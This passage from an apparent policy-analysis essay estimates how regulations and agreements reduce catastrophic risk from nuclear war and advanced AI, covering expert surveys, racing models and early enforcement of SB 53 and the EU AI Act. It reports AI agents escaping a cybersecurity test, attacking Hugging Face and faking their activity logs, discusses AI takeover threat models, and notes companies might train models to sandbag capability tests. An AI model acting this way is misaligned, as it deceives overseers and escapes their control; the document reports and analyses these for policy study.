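Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the categories overlap. If a company released a system too early because of a race, and terrorists used it to design a weapon, the resulting deaths could count under three of the four headings. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, so their survey doesn't give the total risk from AI or the total reduction in that risk.

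### Halving the risk of nuclear war

Asking about specific policies removes some of this vagueness. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked about six measures against nuclear war. In a first survey, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. A month later, nearly all of them answered a second survey on policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

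Of the six policies, participants liked a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews best. The network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk even after physical damage or a cyberattack. In the reviews, each of those states would look for ways its weapons might be used by accident or mistake and plan how to prevent such use.

| Median answers | Experts | Superforecasters |
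|---|---|---|
| Risk before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Relative reduction from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Relative reduction from the reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Relative reduction from all six policies | 50% | 42% |
| Implied absolute reduction from all six | 2.5 points | 0.42 points |

The groups nearly agree on what proportion of the risk the six policies would remove. But the absolute reductions in the last row, which are each group's baseline multiplied by its relative reduction, differ by a factor of six. If every such catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the policies would prevent an expected 250,000 deaths by the experts' estimates and 42,000 by the superforecasters'.

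An expert may think nuclear war is five times as likely as a superforecaster does, while both think that about half of all nuclear wars would start with something the policies address, such as a false alarm. A less encouraging possibility is that people tend to say "about half" when they expect policies to help but have little idea how much. Participants gave lower figures for single policies, which suggests that they at least distinguished a small effort from a large one.

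The experts thought some events would matter as much as the policies. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, which would cancel out the benefit of all six policies. Summits between adversaries made no difference to the median forecast.

The reductions in the table compare the risk if a policy is adopted with the overall forecast, which already includes the chance of adoption. This slightly understates the reductions relative to a future without the policy. The effect is small because participants thought adoption unlikely, with experts giving the network a 15% chance of being adopted. If the overall risk is 5% and the risk with the network is 3.75%, the risk without it is about 5.2%. The risk with the network is then 25% lower than the overall forecast and 28% lower than the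 risk without it.

### Why separate effects do not add up

The experts' estimates of a 25% cut in risk from the network and a 20% cut from the reviews add up to 45% only if the two policies would prevent entirely different wars. Imagine 100 futures in which a nuclear catastrophe would otherwise happen. By these estimates, the network alone would prevent it in 25 of them and the reviews alone in 20. If some of those futures are the same, the two policies together would prevent fewer than 45 catastrophes.

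| Relation between the policies | Catastrophes prevented together |
|---|---|
| They prevent entirely different wars | 45 |
| They work independently | 40 |
| The network would prevent every war that the reviews would | 25 |

In the middle row, 75 catastrophes remain with the network in place, and the reviews prevent a fifth of those, or 15 more. Some overlap seems likely, because both policies address accidents and misunderstandings. A review might fix the fault that causes a false alarm, while the network might let two leaders work out that the alarm was false. Adding the policies' separate reductions can also give impossible totals, since five policies that each cut the risk by 25% would appear to remove 125% of it.

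By the experts' estimates, the network and the reviews would together cut the risk by 40% if they worked independently, and all six policies would cut it by 50%, so the other four add only 10 percentage points. Either those four are weak, or they prevent many of the same wars as the first two. By the superforecasters' estimates, the first two would cut the risk by about 24% and all six by 42%, so the other four add more, about 18 points.

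Some policies achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, protecting a model against jailbreaks does little if anyone can download and retrain it, and keeping its weights private does little if it will give dangerous instructions to any customer who asks, but doing both could help a great deal.

DNA screening and the AI safeguards are more likely to overlap, because an attacker who needs both instructions and DNA fails if either is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would stop 60% of attackers, independently of the other. The first to take effect stops 60 of every 100 attackers. The second stops 60% of the remaining 40, or 24, so together they stop 84. A legislator deciding whether to add the second measure should therefore expect it to stop 24 attackers, even though its supporters can truthfully say it would stop 60 if adopted alone.

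### What funding might achieve

Williams and colleagues also asked how likely governments were to decide within about three years to adopt each policy, and how likely they would be to do so if someone spent $500 million trying to make that happen.

| Chance of adoption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Network, without the funding | 15% | 10% |
| Network, with $500 million | 25% | 18% |
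| Reviews, without the funding | 15% | 7% |
| Reviews, with $500 million | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying the increase in the chance of adoption by the policy's relative reduction and by the baseline gives a rough estimate of what the money would achieve. For the experts and the reviews, this is

0.15 × 20% × 5% = 0.15 percentage points.

The experts' figure for the network is 0.125 points. The superforecasters' figures are 0.012 points for the network and 0.003 for the reviews.

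A funder who trusted the experts would therefore slightly prefer to fund the reviews, while one who trusted the superforecasters would get four times as much from the network as from the reviews. The two groups nearly agreed about the relative effect of the whole package, but their figures for the reviews differ by a factor of 50. The gap is this large because the calculation multiplies their disagreements about the baseline, the effect of the reviews and how much money would help.

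These are conditional forecasts too, so the money deserves less credit if people are more likely to spend it when governments are already receptive.

### Judgements about whole strategies

Some researchers have given their own figures for much more ambitious AI strategies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five, ordered by the political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

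Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Despite this gap, he concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, after considering how likely and how risky each plan is.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses similar letters for a different set of plans. His group's Plan A, the subject of the *AI 2040* scenario, is a verified agreement between the United States and China. It would ban very rapid AI progress driven by automated research, make research on the most advanced systems public, and spread AI among many companies and countries. If the agreement collapsed, its members would destroy the computing power they had built since it began, so that any new race would not start from a more dangerous position.

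In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo gives "something like 15%" as the chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. He compares this risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and says his co-authors have different figures. They give governments a 5–20% chance of adopting Plan A or something like it. He calls these numbers guesses.

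Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, especially in the early years, when they have the least experience. He thinks the next most likely failure is that the agreement breaks down, for example because of a war over Taiwan.

His 15% and Greenblatt's 7% may be compatible, because Greenblatt's figure covers takeover by AI, while "total catastrophe" may cover more. In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, for example, the AI systems stayed under human control, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

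The gap between the best and worst plans may overstate the effect of a policy, because it compares conditional forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people, so the agreement appears to cut the risk from over 50% to 15%. But governments willing to sign such an agreement would probably also fund safety research or act on a worrying test result, which could lower the risk too.

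Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends both on how concerned governments are and on whether they reach an agreement. This invented example separates the effect of the agreement from the effect of political will.

| Governments (invented risks) | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Barely concerned | 50% | 40% |
| Very concerned | 30% | 15% |

The risk is 35 percentage points lower with very concerned governments and an agreement than with unconcerned governments and no agreement. Very concerned governments would face a 30% risk without the agreement and a 15% risk with it, so the agreement accounts for 15 of those points. The other 20 come from what very concerned governments would do without an agreement. If barely concerned governments signed the same agreement, it would lower the risk by only 10 points, perhaps because they would enforce it badly.

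The full 35 points are relevant to someone who hopes both to change governments' attitudes and to win the agreement. Greenblatt advises focusing on building political will under Plan E, in which almost nobody is making an effort. But a legislator deciding whether to support the agreement is part of a government that already has some level of concern, and needs an estimate of the agreement's effect at that level.

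The *AI 2040* scenario makes the mixture especially hard to separate because it assumes favourable politics. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader doubts that politicians will link AI to competition with China in the way the plan requires.

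The group's war games have the same limitation. People have played governments, companies and AI systems in about 100 games, and around ten of these assumed that the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says those games went much better on average, but they skipped what may be the hardest political step, which is getting the two countries to agree.

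Comparisons among those ten games are more informative about policy because they all started with the same agreement. In roughly two of them, players limited computing power but did not require companies to open up their research. The players made little progress on safety, a new administration removed the limits, and AI systems took over. That fits Kokotajlo's view that openness matters, though two games with human players are very weak evidence.

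The group calls a complete halt to the development of new AI systems Plan S. Like Plan A, it would need an agreement with China, so comparing the two also holds political will closer to constant. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A because he expects a halt to collapse eventually, perhaps when a new president takes office, before anyone has solved the underlying problems. He says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

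### Which numbers can be compared

The surveys differ in almost every part of the question.

| Catastrophe and respondents | Threshold | Period | Risk without and with the measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, if AI helps non-experts (experts, median) | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 1.25%, 0.4% | 68% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities (experts, mean) | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 5 years | 21.5%, 12% | 44% |
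| Competitive dynamics in AI (experts, mean) | The same | 5 years | 16.6%, 7% | 58% |
| Nuclear war (experts, median) | 10 million deaths | About 20 years | 5%, 2.5% | 50% |
| Nuclear war (superforecasters, median) | 10 million deaths | About 20 years | 1%, 0.58% | 42% |

The two rows on nuclear war can be compared directly, in both percentage points and proportion, because both groups answered the same questions. The two rows from the Delphi study use the same scale and time horizon, but not all of the experts rated both risks.

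Adjusting for the period is fairly easy. If the risk of an epidemic stayed at 1.25% a year for five years, it would come to about 6%, and the safeguards would cut it to about 2%. That 4-point reduction looks closer to the 9.5 points for dangerous capabilities, but the Delphi study also counts financial losses in which nobody dies, and the epidemic figures assume that AI already has a dangerous ability.

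Means and medians can also differ greatly. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Some of the gap between the Delphi figures and the others may come from this difference.

The relative reductions are closer together, between 42% and 68%, and depend less on the baseline. But each applies only to the risk in its own row, not to the total risk from AI.

The ratios are similar, but they come from measures of very different strength, so they don't give a standard figure to apply to a new law. Greenblatt's estimates would give a relative reduction of 91%, but it doesn't belong in the table because the governments in his Plans A and E differ in much more than the policy.

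## How companies and states react to a rule

A policy's effect depends on how companies and governments respond to it. A rule's direct effect is the change in risk if everyone it does not cover carries on as before. The policy effect is the total effect, which also includes their reactions. It can be larger or smaller than the direct effect, or have the opposite sign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each carry a 6% risk of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or 11.6%. A rule halves the first developer's risk to 3%. If nothing else changed, the total would fall to 8.8%. But some of the first developer's work moves to the second, which the rule doesn't cover, and the second developer's risk rises to 10%. The total is then

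1 − 0.97 × 0.90 = 12.7%.

The rule directly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points, but its total effect is to raise it by 1.1 points. The rule stops helping when the second developer's risk, x, reaches about 8.9%, the solution to 0.97 × (1 − x) = 0.94 × 0.94.

### Work that moves elsewhere

If the rule only moved half of the first developer's work to an equally careful competitor, the competitor's risk would rise to 9% and the total would hardly change. Displacement clearly raises the total risk only when the work goes to a less careful developer. Displacement is strongest when an unregulated developer is already nearly as capable and can easily take on the staff and customers. It is weakest when the rule controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, or covers everyone who sells in a large market.

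AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, whereas American critics of regulation often worry about displacement to China. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to steal or to distil (train their own models on). The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because so much Chinese progress depends on American work. If the second developer in the invented example copies the first, its risk might fall to 5% and the total risk to 7.9%, so the rule's total effect would be larger than its direct effect.

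This argument holds only while the follower is behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same figures to conclude that the leading country's regulator has room for about a year of delay. A unilateral American limit might therefore lower the risk from Chinese development for a year and raise it afterwards. The one-year estimate is the forecasters' judgement, though the record of export controls is relevant to it.

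### Racing by rivals

A rule can also change how much risk rivals are willing to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

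Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. No team can gain by changing its safety level when these balance, at

s = μ/(e × n),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

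| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these cases, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Information also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the top score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

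Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption. Two states again trade safety against performance, but better performance now only improves a state's odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets the size of that improvement. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 65% when it is 6. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because at low decisiveness states have little reason to give up safety for a small improvement in their odds.

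Knowing a rival's capability has two opposing effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, so the race is safer if states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is high, this openness can make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two historical cases, which don't test it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons set off no such race.

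A law that made developers publish their models' capabilities could thus make a race either safer or more dangerous. Publishing proof that a developer has stopped affects a race differently. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The leading firm's progress creates a risk of disaster for both, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do. Faster detection can also backfire at moderate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

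None of these models directly shows what happens when a rule binds only one competitor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works through such a case with three companies. He starts from an AI Futures Project example in which racing companies take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that set the best pace for the three companies jointly would cut the risk to 6%. If only one company adopted that pace, its rivals would slow down a little, cutting the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Gan shows that rivals can instead speed up in response to modest restraint if the prize for commercial leadership is small relative to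 what every surviving company keeps. His figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the actual risk.

Real people may be less calculating than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race rather than on the size of the risk or their general attitude to risk. A rule that leaves one developer behind might therefore lead it to take unsafe risks even when everyone agrees that the danger is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a more hopeful result for states. In its model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable.

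Companies and states are likely to react to a rule by racing hard when a small lead decides who wins, the rivals are closely matched and hostile, and none can check what the others are doing. They race less when the rule binds all of them or when coming second is nearly as good as winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that a mutual pause is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller, and that states race more when they are certain that superintelligence is possible.

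### A limit on the pace of development

A regulator usually knows less than a developer about how dangerous the developer's technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the best rule for a regulator in this position. In their model, a single developer decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the decision. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer learns which partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The developer is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

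An adaptive speed limit sets a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date, and the regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. Below the cap, the developer can do as it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across everything the developer might know and every appetite for risk it might have. A developer that stays below the cap does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for news. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains from that restraint. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.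 Developers therefore can't gain by waiting for the regulator to change the rule.

Slowing down has value because people can use what they learn in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the next step would cause a catastrophe, and that a year of study would reveal the danger, if it exists, 60% of the time. Waiting a year, and cancelling the step if the study finds a danger, would cut the risk from 10% to 4%.

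In Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems, a limit that moves with the evidence, rather than a permanent ban or a fixed threshold, maximises society's expected benefit. That benefit includes the gains from using the technology sooner, so the limit won't always give the lowest probability of catastrophe. The model also leaves out rival developers. If a developer not bound by the limit takes the dangerous step during the year of waiting, the study comes too late. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

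The AI Futures Project warns that capping research at a constant share of computing power gains most of its extra time early, when AI is weaker. Like Bostrom, the group thinks extra time would be worth more later.

### If a slowdown breaks down

Factories can keep making chips while an agreement holds back AI research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the agreement failed, racing might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace of progress. If so, progress would be about three times as fast with ten times the computing power, and ten times as fast with a hundred times the computing power.

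In another invented example, the risk is 20% if countries race now, 10% if they reach an agreement that lasts, and 30% if the agreement collapses and they race with the extra computing power. If the chance of collapse is q, the risk with an agreement is 10% + 20% × q, so the agreement reduces the risk only if q is below 50%. If a collapse instead returned the risk to 20%, the agreement would help unless it was certain to collapse.

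That is why Plan A would have the United States and China destroy any data centres built since their deal. Each country could destroy the other's computing power, but only by losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan describes this stalemate in detail but includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. Without a procedure for deciding whether someone has broken the deal, a country might destroy data centres by mistake or wait until it was too late. Destroying data centres also wouldn't erase better algorithms, which Plan A would have companies publish.

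However, safety research can continue during a slowdown. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If progress were that fast, the risk after a collapse might be lower than 20%, despite the extra computing power. Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's own judgement of what regulation could achieve, so it is not independent evidence.

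### Doing the minimum, or pretending to

A legal minimum can weaken precautions that companies were already taking. Suppose a leading developer tests its models for ten weeks and a smaller one for two, and a law then requires five. If both do only what the law requires, the smaller developer's testing more than doubles, but the most capable models get half as much testing. This reaction is strongest when companies were being careful mainly to avoid blame or to head off regulation, since compliance now gives them a defence. It is weaker when they fear the catastrophe itself or when customers demand more than the law does. A law that makes companies follow their own published safety plans can also encourage them to promise less.

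Companies may also respond to better safety by going faster. Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but doesn't limit the speed of development. If such measures made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace. In the model, companies then devote more computing power to research, so the risk falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

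*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a 2023 forum post, mainly warns that companies will present dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid costly recertification. It compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. One reader replies that regulation has still made air travel extremely safe overall.

Concealment often just wastes a rule's benefit. It raises the risk above the baseline only if pretending to comply does harm in itself. For example, a company might skip a test it would otherwise have run because it would have to report a bad result to the regulator, or the public might trust a meaningless certificate.

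Companies are most tempted to evade a rule when its burden depends on a label they apply themselves. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might train models to do badly on tests of the models' own research ability, or count work on capabilities as safety research. It suggests giving auditors the same access as employees, and requiring companies to publish nearly everything they produce with computing power set aside for safety. If a company disguised capabilities research as safety research, its competitors could then use the results.

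### From weak rules to strong ones

A weak rule may affect risk mostly by making later laws more or less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting duty directly lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, while a strict law passed later would lower it by 5 points. If the reporting duty raises the strict law's chance of passing from 20% to 25%, it lowers the expected risk by another 0.25 points. But if it reduces that chance by more than 2 percentage points, it raises the risk overall.

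Weak rules can make stronger ones easier to introduce later by training inspectors, revealing alarming incidents and settling who is responsible for oversight. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development moderately now would set a precedent and teach governments how to slow it more aggressively later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if that becomes necessary.

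A weak rule can also reduce political interest in a problem by letting legislators say they have already dealt with it. This seems most likely when the rule has a reassuring name and produces no new information. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, with some results in the opposite direction. Even a clear result for individuals might not apply to legislatures.

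### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The strongest argument that regulation makes the world less safe applies when a rule binds only the most careful developers and less careful ones are close behind. Work then moves to those rivals, the regulated companies do only the minimum and disguise what they build, and politicians consider the matter closed. The strongest argument for weak rules is that they cover every serious developer and burden developers so little that few have much reason to leave or hide, while producing the knowledge needed for stronger rules. Commenters on the forum post add that even clumsy regulation slows development, and that a single good provision among many useless ones could be enormously valuable.

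The two sides make different predictions about things researchers could observe. After one country regulates, researchers could track where staff, customers and computing power go, and how much the developers who gain them test their models. They could check whether rivals spend more on research when one company delays a model, and whether companies that used to exceed the new minimum still do. Surprise inspections could show how often a "minor update" was really a new model.

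The effect of weak rules on later ones is harder to measure, because public concern can produce both. Comparing legislatures that narrowly passed a weak bill with those that narrowly rejected one would reduce this problem, since public concern was probably similar in the two groups.

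## What can be learned from rules already in force

Some rules on advanced AI have been in force long enough for researchers to look for reactions of this kind. They can use the record to check whether developers obey a law and whether other early steps toward lowering the probability of catastrophe have happened, but they can't use it to measure how much the law lowers that probability.

### Six links between a campaign and the risk

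A campaign for a law lowers the risk only if it gets the law passed, the law covers the dangerous activity, developers obey it, obeying changes what they do, the change makes a catastrophe less likely, and the law lasts. The table gives each condition an invented value.

| Link | Invented value | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign raises the law's chance of passing | 10 points | Close votes on other laws |
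| The law covers the source of the risk | 80% | Legal texts, facts about developers |
| Developers obey | 90% | Published documents, inspections |
| Obeying changes what they do | 30% | Comparisons with developers not covered |
| The change prevents the catastrophe | 50% | No direct evidence |
| The law is in force when it is needed | 70% | The history of older laws |

If the law passes, it cuts the risk by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 7.6%. With a baseline of 5%, that is 0.38 percentage points. The campaign itself achieves a tenth of this, because it raised the law's chance of passing by only 10 points. (The nuclear study's adoption estimates fill in this first link by asking forecasters.)

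These values are shares of the risk, so a law that covers nine developers out of ten but misses the most reckless one covers much less than 90% of the risk. Raising a low value also helps more than raising a high one. Full compliance would raise the law's effect only from 7.6% to 8.4%, while doubling the share of behaviour that changes would double the effect.

### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and biological incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*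 (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its disclosure duties set no particular standard for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under amendments made in early 2026, New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, so nobody can study compliance with them yet.

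In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A California official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under that law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, according to National Law Review. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also be reportable, and these agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But Mission Local reports that the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

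The AI Act may cover more. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, both laws have a gap at the stage when developers handle their newest and least understood systems.

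A list of common failures can help analysts find such gaps before an accident reveals them. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a set of data and tests for predicting the effects of policies, describes seven common failures.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The decisive developer is abroad, beyond the rule's reach |
| Enforcement gap | Breaking the rule carries no real penalty |
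| Capability leakage | Someone takes a capability out, for instance by stealing weights |
| Open-weight proliferation | Nobody can recall weights after their release |
| Governance lag | The rule or the response comes too late |
| Rivalry acceleration | Competition pushes developers to go faster |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and fail together |

The list draws on 57 cases from AI and from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear policy. Le and colleagues compared their diagnoses of eleven past failures with official inquiries, and eight matched. That is enough to make the list useful for thinking of ways a new law might fail, but it can't show how likely each one is. The EU's duties applied for a year without fines, which was an enforcement gap, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in coverage even though the developer was based in California.

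### Whether developers comply

The easiest part of compliance to check is whether a company has published a document. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish these summaries was already a year old. It mainly helps copyright holders, so the failures show more about companies' respect for the law than about catastrophic risk.

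Governments have missed deadlines too. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), EU member states had until August 2025 to set up a contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so.

Checking whether a company follows its published framework is harder. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework requires for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the release would violate the law if the allegation is true (Fortune, 2026). To settle such a dispute, a regulator needs to know what the company did internally and what its framework means. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date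 if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The number of incident reports is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many incidents occur, how many developers notice and how many the law covers. Suppose 20 incidents happen in the year before a law takes effect and developers report five of them. If 12 happen in the law's first year and developers report nine, reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

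Even a regulator that receives incident reports may not know how many incidents have occurred. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had received reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

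Outside researchers will see even less. The summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires go to the state's emergency office, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office's public reports on incidents must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. These exceptions are reasonable, but they may remove the details that would show how close an incident came to disaster.

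SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way for policymakers to learn about the risks before they choose stronger rules. In the Hugging Face case, though, the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI had let in, who agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked.

### What companies would have done anyway

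A company can comply fully with a law that does not change its behavior. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while X signed only the chapter on safety and Meta did not sign. The signatures do not show what these companies would have done without the AI Act, because the code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

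Some legal duties change developers' behavior more than others. The leading developers would probably have kept publishing safety frameworks without SB 53. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face although California law did not require it to, but it may have had little choice. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Mission Local reports that the press later uncovered an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A broader reporting duty would therefore matter most for incidents that no outsider has noticed.

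The summaries of training data offer cleaner evidence about enforcement. The companies that had not published a summary were already required to do so, but for a year they faced no prospect of a fine. If many of them publish soon after receiving a formal request, enforcement is the likely cause.

Voluntary promises can also weaken over time. The Future of Life Institute has warned that many leading developers are quietly walking back safety commitments, according to KQED. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Although those bans were not safeguards against catastrophe, their reversal shows that today's voluntary practice is a poor guide to a baseline several years ahead.

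Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a law 80% of developers would test for dangerous abilities this year, but only 40% would in five years. If a law keeps the share at 95%, its effect grows from 15 percentage points this year to 55 in five years. A study of the law's first year would measure only the 15-point effect.

### Comparisons that could isolate a law's effect

Researchers can sometimes use companies that a law doesn't cover to estimate what would have happened without it. The earlier comparison of two states' speed limits used this method, called difference-in-differences. The same method could test the effect of SB 53's requirement that developers with annual revenue above $500 million summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Researchers would record how many new models came with such a summary.

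| Developers of advanced models | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Revenue below $500 million | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

The estimated effect is 30 − 15, or 15 percentage points. It is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

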